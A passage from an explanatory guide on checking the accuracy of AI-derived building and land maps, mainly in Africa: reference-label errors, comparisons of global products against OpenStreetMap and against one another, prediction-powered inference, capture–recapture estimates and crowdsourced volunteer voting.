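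Giles Foody, who co-wrote that guide, had already shown that small errors in reference data can cause large errors in estimates of accuracy and area. For example, suppose the earlier estimate for the district with 1,000,000 cells was exactly right, and the labellers make one kind of mistake at a time.

| Labellers' mistake | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent built cells |
|---|---|---|---|
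| None | 90% | 65% | 27,800 |
| They see a building in 1% of empty cells | 90% | 48% | 37,500 |
| They overlook 15% of all buildings, at random | 77% | 65% | 23,600 |
| They overlook half of the buildings that the map also misses | 90% | 79% | 22,900 |

Even if labellers are right about 99% of empty cells, there are so many empty cells that mistakes on the other 1% add nearly 10,000 buildings that don't exist, about as many as the map really misses. These errors raise the estimated built area by a third. Checking more cells would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

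As the last two rows show, a map looks worse than it is when labellers make mistakes independently of it, and better than it is when they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes seem likely for buildings, since both people and models can misidentify thatched roofs. The risk is greatest when labellers use the same images as the model or can see the map's label before giving their own.

Checkers can reduce these errors without leaving the office. The two guides recommend using sharper images than those used to make the map, taken in the same period. They also recommend that several people label each location, and that these labellers neither helped make the map nor can see it. Olofsson and colleagues also recommend that labellers record how sure they are, so that the checker can see whether the map does worse where labellers were unsure. Some projects recruit volunteers, who can label more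 places but whose labels vary more in quality.

### Four building maps against 1.49 million labels

Lahrichi and colleagues used far more labels than any of these random samples, but the locations were not chosen at random. Their comparison of four global products is still the broadest independent test of building area.

The labels come from ORBITaL-Net, a training library of 128,000 image tiles, each about 225 metres across. For each product, the team compared building area cell by cell with the labels, using only cells that lay at least 99% inside a tile. Converting a map from one grid to another adds error, so they ran the test on three grids, two used by GHSL and one used by TEMPO. GlobalBuildingAtlas clearly had the smaller average error on GHSL's grids, but the two products were almost level on TEMPO's grid.

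The table gives results on TEMPO's grid. "Error per cell" is the sum of the absolute errors in all cells, divided by the total labelled area. R² compares a map's squared errors with those of a map that gives every cell the average value. It is 1 for a perfect map, 0 for a map no better than the average, and negative for a worse one.

| Product | Total against labels, worldwide | Error per cell | R², worldwide | Total against labels, Africa | R², Africa |
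|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPO | −7% | 34% | 0.84 | +14% | 0.76 |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | about −12% | 34% | 0.80 | +2% | 0.72 |
| Overture | −20% | 40% | 0.72 | +0.4% | 0.62 |
| GHSL | +24% | 78% | 0.55 | +131% | −0.37 |

GHSL shows more than twice as much building area in the African tiles as the labels do. Its negative R² means that assigning the average built area to every cell would have matched the labels better. GHSL also overestimates built area by 106% in lower-middle-income countries but by only 3% in upper-middle-income ones, so a correction worked out in one group would fail in another.

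Overture's errors cancel out in Africa, so it has the best total there, within 1% of the labels, but its R² is only 0.62. If two villages each have 1,000 square metres of roof and a map gives one 1,600 and the other 400, the total is correct but both villages' figures are wrong. A map with such errors may be good enough for estimating a country's roof area, but not for deciding which village needs a clinic.

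The GlobalBuildingAtlas paper reports inconsistent figures for building area. On one of GHSL's grids, it lists 99.2 million square metres of buildings in the product and 113.9 million in the labels, a gap of 14.7 million, but it gives the difference as 12.9 million. That difference would fit a labelled total of 112.0 million, so the team may have left out cells for which this product had no data. The same mismatch appears on the other two grids. Depending on which numbers are right, the product falls short of the labels by 11% to 13%.

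These percentages can't be scaled up to a whole continent because no location had a known chance of selection. An algorithm chose the images to cover a wide variety of buildings and imaging conditions, and 40–45% of the tiles contain buildings. Most land contains none, so the test gives little weight to false positives in empty areas. It is better evidence for ranking the products than for any one product's error rate in a country such as Niger.

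The labelled images are also mostly older than the maps, with a median year of 2017. Lahrichi and colleagues acknowledged that this favours GlobalBuildingAtlas over TEMPO, because GlobalBuildingAtlas's images are closer in date to the labels. The age gap may also explain why all four products show more building area than the labels in Africa. Clouds could have the same effect, because buildings hidden from the labellers count as empty land. Part of TEMPO's 14% excess may therefore be real buildings that the labels miss. Overture's near-perfect total could be partly luck, with new buildings making up for old ones that it misses. GHSL's excess is probably too large for either the age gap or clouds to explain.

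In dense cities the bias may be in the opposite direction. Where a satellite photographed buildings at an angle, the labellers marked the visible walls as well as the roof, which makes the labelled area too large. TEMPO, GlobalBuildingAtlas and Overture all had their biggest shortfalls, between 13% and 25%, in the most densely populated cells, and the labelled walls may account for some of that. ORBITaL-Net has no tiles in Europe, so the study's results cannot be used to rank the products there.

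### Combining a few labels with the whole map

A random sample is unbiased but small, while a map covers everything and contains errors. Prediction-powered inference is a way to use both. It starts from the map's answer and corrects it by the average error found in the labelled sample:

Estimate = average of the map over the whole area + average of (label − map value) over the checked cells

Suppose the checker draws 1,000 cells from the whole map of the same district, without strata. The map marks 2% of all cells as built, so the sample should contain about 20 such cells, but by chance it contains 24. People find buildings in 22 of these 24 and in 10 cells that the map marks as empty, 32 in all.

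People found 32 built cells in the sample of 1,000, which scales up to an estimate of 32,000 built cells in the whole area, give or take 10,900. Prediction-powered inference instead starts from the 20,000 built cells on the map and uses the sample to correct that total. The map had 24 built cells in the sample, 8 fewer than people found, so the method adds 8,000 and estimates 28,000, give or take 6,800. Getting a margin that narrow from labels alone would take about 2,600 checks.

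The map shows that the sample included too many built cells, and the formula adjusts for this. The map also leaves less to estimate, because it differs from the labels in only 12 of the 1,000 cells. With a worse map, the correction would vary more from sample to sample and the gain would shrink. Some versions of the formula therefore multiply the map's contribution by an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased, and that with a suitable weight it is never less precise than an estimate from the labels alone.

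Shirota's *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) traces the idea behind prediction-powered inference to survey methods from the 1970s that combined full but imperfect records with a small sample. The area formulas earlier in this section also use a map to make an estimate from labels more precise. The newer method differs mainly in that it applies to a wider range of questions and can use any model's output without assumptions about its errors.

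*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of combining a map with labels to relationships between variables, such as how forest cover changes with elevation in the United States. The forest example used 67,968 map points and 500 labels. The map alone made the relationship look weaker than it is, and its confidence interval did not contain the true value. The labels alone gave an interval that contained the true value but was wide. The combined estimate was unbiased and had a much narrower interval. Across the team's examples, adding the map gave the same precision as having up to 17 times as many labels. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) refined the method and estimated the deforestation rate in the Amazon from satellite predictions and 800 labels, with intervals 9% narrower than those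 of an earlier version.

Both Lu and colleagues and Sialelli and colleagues want mapmakers to publish a random set of labelled locations with each map so that users can correct their own estimates. A single accuracy figure is not enough for this because it does not show where the errors are or in which direction.

### Labels from places that were easy to reach

All of this needs labels from a random sample, but field teams rarely collect them that way. They label what they can see from the road and skip small plots and steep ground. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how much this bias matters and tried to correct for it.

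They worked in five European regions where farmers declare the crop on every parcel to claim subsidies, so the correct label for each parcel was available. They imitated six habits of field teams: staying near roads, staying near villages, avoiding high ground, avoiding slopes, working in a single pilot area and choosing large parcels. In each simulated campaign, they drew 1,000 labels in one of these ways, trained a model to separate the region's main crop from the others, and compared its cross-validation score with its actual score on 5,000 randomly chosen parcels. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the main crop and the F1 for everything else.

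Ordinary cross-validation overstated performance most, by 0.20, in the Slovenian region of Goriška when the sample favoured large parcels. Sampling near roads or villages made almost no difference. In Osnabrück, Germany, none of these sampling choices mattered much. A biased sample overstates performance only if the model does worse in the places the sample leaves out.

Blocked splits barely helped in the worst cases and still overstated the score by as much as 0.18. Distance-matched splits did little better, because all the labels came from the parcels the team favoured.

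The correction gives each labelled parcel a weight. To calculate the weights, Zaytar and colleagues used satellite data to train a second model to tell labelled parcels from randomly chosen ones. A labelled parcel gets a large weight if it resembles many parcels in the region but few in the labelled set. When they applied prediction-powered inference with these weights, the largest error fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Ordinary cross-validation with the same weights did almost as well, so most of the improvement came from the weights and little from the map's predictions. The 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing the true score 89% of the time overall and 85% in the hardest cases.

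The team chose regions where they expected large gaps, so 0.20 is closer to a worst case than a typical one. However, European parcels are larger than most African fields, and a real campaign often combines several of these habits.

They also applied the method to three sets of labels from Kenya, where nobody has a complete record to compare with. The estimate changed most for Helmets, a set of 2,478 labels from helmet cameras worn by people travelling along roads. A model trained on these labels to tell cropland from other land had a macro-F1 of 0.93 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.76 in a blocked test, while the weighted estimate was 0.61. For the other two sets, the estimate changed by less than 0.1, well within its margin of error.

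Much of the drop comes from the Helmets labels. Each photo supplied one crop label, for the field in view, and one non-crop label, for the camera's own position on the road. Trees cover 44% of the region, but too few of the labels are of trees. A model can therefore score very well on these labels by learning to distinguish fields from roads, even if it classifies woodland poorly.

The corrected figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.82. A few labels from unusual places received very large weights, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 20 equally weighted labels. The study gives good reason to distrust the 0.93 but only a rough idea of the real score. Weighting also cannot correct for kinds of land that have no labels. When people can identify the type of land from satellite images, as they can with cropland, a few hundred labels at random points in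 the region would probably give a better estimate than the 2,478 roadside labels.

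## Comparing an AI map with OpenStreetMap and with other AI maps

When nobody can pay for a random sample, mapmakers usually compare their map with one that already exists. This costs little and covers a whole country at once. In Africa the choice is mostly between OpenStreetMap and other AI-derived maps, since Chamberlain and colleagues found no open national building dataset there. All of these maps have gaps and errors, so a disagreement between two of them does not show which is wrong.

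### When the reference misses buildings

Suppose a district has 1,250 buildings. An AI-derived map shows 1,000, of which 900 are real and 100 are false positives. Volunteers have drawn 375 of the district's buildings in OpenStreetMap, and 270 of those are also on the AI map.

| | In OpenStreetMap | Not in OpenStreetMap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, on the AI map | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Real, missing from the AI map | 105 | 245 | 350 |
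| False, on the AI map | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A checker who treats OpenStreetMap as ground truth finds a match for 270 of the 1,000 buildings on the AI map and reports a precision of 27%. The real precision is 90%, because 630 of the 730 unmatched buildings are real ones that volunteers have not drawn yet, and only 100 are false. Even a perfect map of all 1,250 buildings would score only 30%, the completeness of OpenStreetMap in this district (the share of real buildings it contains).

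Measuring recall against OpenStreetMap gives the correct figure. The AI map contains 270 of the 375 buildings in OpenStreetMap and 900 of the 1,250 real buildings, which is 72% in both cases. The figures match only because the AI map finds the buildings that volunteers mapped at the same rate as the others.

*Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) makes this kind of comparison in five cities.

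| City and AI map | Outlines on the AI map | Outlines in OpenStreetMap | AI outlines with a match | OpenStreetMap outlines with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accra, Google | 2,619,136 | 292,038 | 8% | 61% |
| Accra, Microsoft | 1,316,415 | 292,038 | 11% | 46% |
| Caracas, Google | 387,049 | 12,395 | 4% | 57% |
| Caracas, Microsoft | 179,303 | 12,395 | 4% | 41% |
| Nairobi, Microsoft | 325,532 | 500,238 | 41% | 25% |
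| Berlin, Google and Microsoft combined | 362,174 | 499,530 | 63% | 45% |
| Houston, Microsoft | 1,363,472 | 791,895 | 53% | 89% |

The table omits Google's result for Nairobi because the paper gives the same total there for Google as for Microsoft, 325,532, which is probably a copying mistake. With that total, about 103,000 Google outlines would match about 204,000 OpenStreetMap outlines, while in every other comparison the AI map has more matched outlines than OpenStreetMap.

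Google has nine building outlines in Accra for every one in OpenStreetMap. Even if Google had found every building in OpenStreetMap, only about 11% of its outlines could have had a match, so the actual match rate of 8% is almost useless for judging its precision.

The last column is more useful, because it estimates recall. By that measure, Microsoft missed three-quarters of the buildings that volunteers had drawn in Nairobi. Recall in Berlin was 45%, no better than for Microsoft's map of Accra. Okyere and colleagues nevertheless saw a clear contrast between rich and poor cities, partly because the matched outlines fit more closely in rich ones. The average overlap was 0.84 in Houston and 0.68 in Berlin, against 0.56 in Accra and 0.46 in Caracas for Microsoft's outlines. But they calculated this average only for pairs in which the shared area covered at least 51% of the AI outline, so missed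 buildings do not lower it.

### Estimating the buildings that neither map shows

In the example, 245 buildings are missing from both maps, and no comparison can observe them directly. A checker can still estimate how many there are. If the AI map finds 72% of the buildings in OpenStreetMap and is just as good at finding the others, then its 900 real buildings are 72% of the total:

Total = (real buildings on the AI map × buildings in OpenStreetMap) / matches = 900 × 375 / 270 = 1,250

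Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, works with any two lists of the same things.

The formula needs the number of real buildings on the AI map, which the comparison does not provide. A checker who used all 1,000 detections would get 1,389 buildings. The checker can estimate the real number by checking a few hundred random detections by hand, which takes fairly little work because there is no empty land to search. The checker also has to match the outlines correctly. If the two maps are slightly misaligned and the checker misses 30 of the 270 matches, the estimate rises to 1,406. Both maps should describe the same year, since a house built after the volunteers finished can't have a match.

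The assumption that the two maps are independent is the one that fails most often. Large metal roofs are easy for both a model and a volunteer to spot. Suppose 500 of the buildings have large roofs and 750 have small ones, and both maps are more complete for the large ones.

| | All buildings | Real buildings on the AI map | In OpenStreetMap | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large roofs | 500 | 480 (96%) | 300 (60%) | 288 |
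| Small roofs | 750 | 420 (56%) | 75 (10%) | 42 |
| Total | 1,250 | 900 | 375 | 330 |

The AI map still has 900 real buildings and OpenStreetMap 375, but the number of matches rises from 270 to 330. The formula gives 900 × 375 / 330, or about 1,023 buildings. The AI map's recall appears to be 330 out of 375, or 88%, when it is really 72%. The checker would conclude that about 78 buildings are missing from both maps. The real number is 305, and 297 of them have small roofs.

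Applying the formula to each size separately corrects the error here. It gives 480 × 300 / 288 = 500 large roofs and 420 × 75 / 42 = 750 small ones. But the estimate for small roofs depends on only 42 matches, so its margin of error would be about ±140. Splitting by size also doesn't correct for other reasons both maps miss the same buildings, such as tree cover or thatch, so it is safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum.

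The estimate can also be too high if volunteers concentrate on remote villages that the AI map tends to miss, because there will be too few matches.

Some evidence suggests that real maps share preferences of this kind. Chamberlain and colleagues found that in the median African country, 50% of Ecopia's outlines were in rural areas, compared with 38% of Microsoft's and 34% of OpenStreetMap's. Microsoft and OpenStreetMap therefore both lean towards towns. In rural Egypt and Western Sahara, a typical 100-metre cell with any OpenStreetMap data has a single building but more than 400 square metres of roof. In most countries, the typical rural figure is below 100 square metres. Volunteers in Egypt and Western Sahara had probably drawn mostly large structures, or one outline around several small ones.

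The estimate can depend heavily on which AI map is combined with OpenStreetMap. In Accra, using Microsoft's outlines gives about 2.9 million buildings, and using Google's gives 4.3 million. In Caracas, the estimates are 437,000 and 679,000. Nobody had removed the false positives from either AI map, and Google's appears to split single buildings into several outlines more often. In Caracas, 24% of the OpenStreetMap outlines touched more than one Google outline, while 6% touched more than one Microsoft outline. Omissions shared by OpenStreetMap and Microsoft probably also lower the Microsoft estimates. The figures do not show how much each factor affects the estimates.

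For power lines, a checker could count kilometres instead of buildings, but the two maps would probably be even less independent. Gridfinder infers routes partly from roads, and volunteers who trace lines on satellite images are likely to spot those beside roads first. A line that crosses open country to a single mine could easily be missing from both maps.

### How much OpenStreetMap contains

A checker who knew how complete OpenStreetMap was in a city could correct the apparent precision by dividing it by that completeness. In the first example, 27% divided by 30% gives the true precision of 90%. *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) estimated completeness for 13,189 urban centres, which together hold about half of the world's population.

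The researchers had reference data on building area for about half of these centres, some from governments and some from Microsoft. They trained a random forest to predict the building area of each square kilometre from land cover, population, night-time lights, a human development index and the length of main roads. They then divided the building area mapped in OpenStreetMap as of January 2023 by the predicted area.

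The average centre was 24% complete. Completeness was above 80% in 1,848 centres and below 20% in 9,163. The average was 71% in Europe and Central Asia, 30% in sub-Saharan Africa, 12% in the Middle East and North Africa and 9% in South Asia.

Sub-Saharan Africa is above the world average because of organised mapping by aid organisations and their volunteers, which accounts for more than half of all building edits in the region. As a result, centres in the least developed regions averaged 28%, while those in the two middle groups averaged 15% and 17%. OpenStreetMap's completeness therefore depends a good deal on where someone once ran a campaign, which may have followed an epidemic or a flood, so the well-mapped places are not a random sample of a country.

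Completeness also varies within cities. In Abidjan, Herfort and colleagues found large blocks that volunteers had mapped completely, while whole neighbourhoods were missing. A checker can compare the maps only inside the complete blocks. An AI detection without a match there is probably either false or a building newer than the volunteers' images, so the comparison gives a reasonable estimate of precision. That estimate may not hold in the unmapped neighbourhoods.

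The completeness percentages are probably somewhat too high. Herfort and colleagues acknowledged that buildings missing from Microsoft's data would make their model predict too little building area. If the predictions were 20% too low, a city estimated to be 30% complete would actually be 24% complete. The road lengths also came from OpenStreetMap, so where volunteers had drawn few roads, the model may have predicted too little building area and made the city seem better mapped than it was. Road mapping had barely begun in about 6% of sub-Saharan centres.

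In tests on areas held back from training, the model's completeness estimates were off by an average of 5.5 percentage points worldwide and 9 points in sub-Saharan Africa. An error of 9 points matters a lot when the estimate is 30%, because the true value could be 39% or 21%. Dividing an apparent precision of 27% by those values gives 69% or an impossible 129%. The study covers only places with at least 50,000 people, and the team warned against applying its results to rural areas.

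### Comparing AI maps with one another

AI-derived maps usually contain far more buildings than OpenStreetMap, which makes it appealing to check one AI map against another. Chamberlain and colleagues compared the Google, Microsoft, Ecopia and OpenStreetMap maps available in January 2023 across 879 provinces and states in Africa.

In Oromia, Ethiopia, for example, Google had 14.8 million buildings, Ecopia 13.2 million and Microsoft 2.2 million. The gap is probably due more to places Microsoft never processed than to buildings its model missed. Microsoft skipped areas where its images dated from before 2014, and areas far from roads and towns where it thought detections were unlikely. Its map omitted all of Kinshasa, one of Africa's largest cities. OpenStreetMap had the fewest buildings overall, but it had more than Microsoft in 264 of the 879 provinces.

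Microsoft publishes a file showing which areas it covered, so users can tell areas without buildings from areas it never processed. Google and Ecopia published no such file. Comparisons should exclude places that any of the maps never covered. Otherwise, buildings in places where a model was never run will be counted as buildings it missed.

Chamberlain and colleagues then divided the continent into cells of about 100 metres and marked each cell in which a map showed at least one building. The Google and Ecopia maps agreed most closely, with a median overlap of 0.60 across countries. The median was 0.33 for comparisons involving Microsoft and 0.21 for those involving OpenStreetMap. Agreement was much higher in towns. In southern Africa, the median overlap among the three companies' maps was 0.65 in rural areas and 0.94 in urban centres.

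The urban figure overstates how well the maps agree on buildings, because two maps agree on a cell as soon as each finds one building in it. Suppose two maps each find 70% of all buildings, independently of each other. Among cells with a single building, 49% would be marked by both maps and 91% by at least one, so the overlap would be 0.54. Among cells with ten buildings, both maps would mark nearly every cell and the overlap would be almost 1, even though each map misses 30% of the buildings. In urban centres in Sudan and Burkina Faso, the typical number of buildings per cell differed by more than 20 between maps.

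*Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, a preprint by Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2024), compared Google's buildings with the settlement layers of Meta and GRID3 in 42 African countries, using 100-metre cells. The average overlap between pairs of maps ranged from 0.23 in Somalia to 0.62 in Lesotho, with a mean of 0.43 across countries. In the 37 countries with all three maps, 108 million cells were marked as settled in at least one map, and only 24% of those were marked as settled in all three.

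Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. GRID3 draws a boundary around a whole settlement, including land between and around the houses, so it marks more cells. In Madagascar it marked 6.7 cells per square kilometre, while Google and Meta marked 2.4 to 2.6.

To separate this effect from real disagreement, Sekara and colleagues calculated the highest overlap possible given each map's number of settled cells. A map with 100 settled cells can overlap by at most 0.1 with a map that has 1,000. In Rwanda, the overlap was 0.57 out of a possible 0.64, so most of the shortfall from 1 came from the maps marking different amounts of land. In Madagascar, it was 0.31 out of a possible 0.56, so the maps also marked different places.

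Larger cells should hide small shifts between maps. Doubling the cell width to 200 metres raised the overlap from 0.57 to 0.75 in Rwanda and from 0.45 to 0.64 in Burundi. In Djibouti and Gabon, even cells 3 kilometres wide made almost no difference, so the disagreement there cannot come from outlines that are a few metres out of place.

The journal version, *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (2025), replaced GRID3 with Microsoft's footprints and covered 44 countries. The change removes the problem of GRID3's wider boundaries but introduces Microsoft's coverage gaps. The paper confirmed that the overlap between maps varies a great deal by country and is considerably affected by geography and socio-economic conditions. The figures here describe the preprint's three maps, so they do not apply to the journal version's different set.

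In the preprint, the average overlap in Mozambique was 0.87 in the capital, Maputo, and 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the country's poorest province. Cabo Delgado is also one of the conflict areas that appear to be missing from Google's 2022 data. If the Google data in the preprint had the same gap and covered none of the province, the two pairs that include Google would have an overlap of zero, and the third pair, Meta and GRID3, would need an overlap of 0.36 to produce the average of 0.12.

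On that assumption, Google's missing data would explain about a third of the difference between Cabo Delgado and Maputo. If Google covered part of the province, the missing data would explain less. An overlap of 0.36 would still be far below Maputo's, as one would expect when comparing scattered villages with a dense city where most cells contain buildings.

The same problem may affect Sekara and colleagues' broader finding that maps agree more in regions with a higher human development index. The correlation is 0.41, so the index accounts for about 17% of the variation in agreement. Conflict areas tend to be poor, so some of this pattern may reflect Google's decision to withhold data rather than the difficulty of detecting buildings in poor places. Repeating the analysis without the areas Google excluded would show how much.

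### Circular checking

Two maps can also agree because one copied from the other. Circular checking means testing a map against data that helped to make it. The risk is high for global building maps because their makers reuse each other's work.

| Product | What it takes from other maps |
|---|---|
| Overture | Outlines from OpenStreetMap, Esri Community Maps, Google, Microsoft and an East Asian dataset |
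| GlobalBuildingAtlas | Training labels mostly from OpenStreetMap; outlines from OpenStreetMap, Google, Microsoft and an East Asian dataset |
| TEMPO | Training targets from Google's yearly building maps; Overture's buildings as an extra input |
| GHSL | For 2018, training data from its own earlier maps, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenStreetMap |

Copying outlines from OpenStreetMap into the AI map distorts the comparison most. Suppose the maker of the AI map in the first example adds all 375 OpenStreetMap buildings to it. The map gains the 105 buildings it lacked and now shows 1,005 real ones, a recall of 80%. A checker who compares the new map with OpenStreetMap finds all 375 buildings and reports a recall of 100%. The two-list formula gives a total of exactly 1,005, which implies that the map is missing no buildings. A careless comparison with OpenStreetMap would overstate the completeness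 of GlobalBuildingAtlas and Overture in the same way.

TEMPO's dependence on other maps is less obvious. It was trained to match yearly maps from Google, which Google made with a model that reads 10-metre images and was itself trained to imitate the output of another model that reads 50 cm images. Glazer and colleagues also gave TEMPO the Overture map as an input alongside the satellite image, so when TEMPO and Overture both show a hamlet, TEMPO may show it because Overture does. Overture includes Google's outlines, so a false building from Google could appear in both the input and the target, and training would then teach TEMPO to repeat it.

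The team blanked out between 20% and 100% of the Overture input in half of the training samples to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. They also kept comparisons with other products, which they called alignment, separate from validation against hand-drawn labels. By the same reasoning, Lahrichi and colleagues' test against hand labels is better evidence than any agreement among these four products.

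Training on OpenStreetMap creates a weaker dependence. The model can learn the volunteers' habits, though it does not copy individual buildings. If volunteers tend to leave out sheds, the model learns to treat sheds as background, and a comparison with OpenStreetMap will not count sheds missing from both maps as errors.

Niroshan and Carswell (2025) made a rare comparison of training sources in *Evaluating GeoAI-Generated Data for Maintaining VGI Maps*. They trained one building model on OpenStreetMap and another on outlines from Ireland's national mapping agency, then compared the output of both with the agency's outlines. The model trained on agency data scored 88% for completeness, and the one trained on OpenStreetMap scored 79%. They attributed the gap to the agency's better data. That is plausible, but the agency-trained model may have scored higher partly because its training data and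 the reference came from the same source. The models also used different images, and Niroshan and Carswell acknowledged that their design cannot separate the effects of images and labels.

Their test has another weakness. In their results, neither model missed any buildings, which is hard to believe of any detector. According to their description, they started from the AI outlines and used those coordinates to fetch the matching agency outlines, so a building the model missed would probably never have entered the comparison. Their completeness score therefore mainly shows how often a model split one building into several pieces, which they counted as a failure.

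Sometimes a map's label doesn't show that it contains copied data. Chamberlain and colleagues pointed out that the Daylight Map Distribution adds Microsoft's buildings to OpenStreetMap data, and that Esri's ArcGIS software offered the result as a background map labelled "OpenStreetMap". Anyone who checked Microsoft's buildings against that map would partly be comparing Microsoft's data with itself.

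Google and Microsoft built their models separately, and Google's labellers drew its training labels by hand, so agreement between those two maps is stronger evidence than agreement between either one and Overture. The two maps are still not fully independent, because two models can both miss a thatched roof under a tree, and companies may buy images from the same supplier. Microsoft and Ecopia both used Maxar images, for example, so the same cloud could hide a village from both.

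### The dispute over importing AI data into OpenStreetMap

OpenStreetMap is most useful as a reference when people have drawn it without help from AI. Its contributors have disagreed about whether to keep AI out of it, though mostly for reasons unrelated to its use as a reference.

Soon after Google released its map of buildings in Africa, a contributor suggested in a forum thread, *What about importing Open Building?*, that importing it into OpenStreetMap could speed up humanitarian mapping. Google's first version had 516 million buildings, more than the roughly 450 million that Zhu and colleagues later counted in OpenStreetMap for the whole world. Volunteers would need many years to draw that many by hand, which is too long for a relief team planning for a flood next month.

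According to the thread, members of the OpenStreetMap Foundation had also raised two objections in a discussion. Google's licence was not compatible with OpenStreetMap's, so an import would need Google's permission, and some people who had looked at the data thought it contained too many errors. The licence is no longer a problem, because by the 2022 version Google also offered the data under the Open Database License, which OpenStreetMap uses.

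The errors remain a serious objection at this scale. If 10% of 516 million detections were false, an import would add more than 50 million buildings that do not exist, and volunteers would have to find and delete them. OpenStreetMap also has a code of conduct for automated edits. As Niroshan and Carswell describe it, anyone adding AI-generated data should consult the community first, be open about the process and have people check the results.

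Herfort and colleagues thought a large direct import of Microsoft's building outlines into OpenStreetMap was unlikely. In their view, OpenStreetMap's main advantage is that people continually verify it, which makes it a different type of data from automatic detections. They preferred tools that show an AI outline to a mapper, who accepts or rejects it. However, they also cited evidence that importing roads had made contributors more active, especially those who were already keen. Companies' own mappers had made less than 2% of all building edits but had edited nearly 20% of the road network.

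Users who want the combined coverage can already get it from Overture, which leaves OpenStreetMap unchanged. This weakens the case for a bulk import, at least for those who only need to download the data. Overture is less useful to local mappers who want to correct and extend the buildings themselves.

OpenStreetMap also becomes a less independent reference as mappers add AI outlines to it. A mapper who reviews outlines one at a time will remove many false positives but is less likely to notice a building the model missed. OpenStreetMap would then increasingly share the AI maps' omissions, and their apparent recall would rise even if the maps had not improved.

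A checker can partly avoid this problem by using OpenStreetMap's edit history, which records when someone created or changed each feature. Herfort and colleagues used it to reconstruct the map for every year since 2008. In Uganda, where Microsoft first published buildings in 2019, a checker could compare a newer AI map with OpenStreetMap as it stood in 2018. That version would be smaller and older, and the checker would still have to find out whether the AI model was trained on it.

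## Volunteers as checkers

Checking a map well requires people to look at thousands of places, which few mapping teams can afford. Some projects therefore recruit volunteers online to answer a simple question about each satellite image. A single volunteer makes many mistakes, so organisers usually collect several answers per image and combine them.

### How a crowdsourced check works

An organiser cuts the images of an area into small square tiles and picks a question with a short answer, such as whether a tile contains a building. Several volunteers judge each tile separately. The organiser then applies a rule, often a simple majority, to decide what the tile contains.

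MapSwipe, a phone app, shows volunteers six tiles at a time. They tap a tile to mark it as "building", "maybe" or "bad imagery", and leave it alone if they see no building. This is quick, but the app records the same answer whether a volunteer looked carefully and found nothing or hardly looked. In the year to July 2017, about 7,500 people gave more than 30 million answers on over nine million tiles, or only about three per tile, according to Herfort's *MapSwipe*, a dataset of the app's early results.

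Geo-Wiki and Picture Pile come from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. *New Directions in Mapping the Earth's Surface with Citizen Science* (See, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes typical tasks. In one Geo-Wiki campaign, volunteers shaded the parts of each grid cell that were more than half cropland. Geo-Wiki also lets them mark an answer as unsure. In Picture Pile, volunteers compared two images of a place from different dates and swiped right if they saw deforestation.

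The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises mapping for aid work, uses review instead of voting. Its Tasking Manager website divides an area into squares. One volunteer draws everything in a square into OpenStreetMap, and a more experienced one checks the result. Lopez-Pellicer, Re and colleagues counted 38,893 contributors and 312,289 mapping tasks in 746 HOT projects between December 2021 and November 2023. HOT also runs fAIr, a free tool that lets mappers adapt an existing building detector to local images they have labelled. The mappers then correct the outlines the detector suggests.

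### Combining the votes

Suppose each volunteer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least three out of five are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94%

Volunteers make the same mistakes when the image is at fault. If it is blurred or was taken before the village was built, everyone will miss the houses. Suppose every volunteer gets one tile in ten wrong for this reason, and each is right on 89% of the rest. Each volunteer's overall accuracy is still about 80%.

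| Volunteers per tile | Majority right, unrelated mistakes | Majority right, one tile in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 90% |

If the images for one tile in ten mislead all the volunteers into the same wrong answer, the majority cannot be right on more than 90% of tiles, however many people vote. These tiles also look the most reliable, because everyone agrees on them. A newer or sharper image would help, but more votes would not.

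Even 94% accuracy may be too low where buildings are rare. If 200 of 10,000 tiles contain a building, and the volunteers' vote is right 94% of the time on both built and empty tiles, the vote would correctly mark 188 built tiles but also wrongly mark 588 empty ones. Only about a quarter of the marked tiles would contain a building.

Volunteers may instead overlook small huts but rarely mark one on bare ground, in which case a majority rule is too strict. Suppose each volunteer notices 40% of huts and wrongly marks 2% of empty tiles. Requiring three votes out of five finds 63 of the 200 huts, with about one false detection. Requiring only two votes finds 133 huts, with about 38 false detections. The organiser needs some tiles with known answers to choose between these rules.

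### Weighting volunteers without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless volunteer as much as a careful one. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for combining several doctors' judgements of the same patients, and it also works for volunteers and tiles. It estimates how reliable each person is without any known answers:

1. Take the share of "yes" votes on each tile as a first guess at the probability that it contains a building.
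2. Using these guesses, estimate how often each volunteer answers "yes" on tiles with a building and how often on empty ones. Estimate the overall share of tiles with a building too.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each tile.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method has estimated that 20% of tiles contain a building. Ama answers "yes" on 90% of tiles with a building and 5% of empty ones. Ben and Carla each answer "yes" on 60% of tiles with a building and 40% of empty ones. On one tile, Ama answers "yes" and the other two answer "no".

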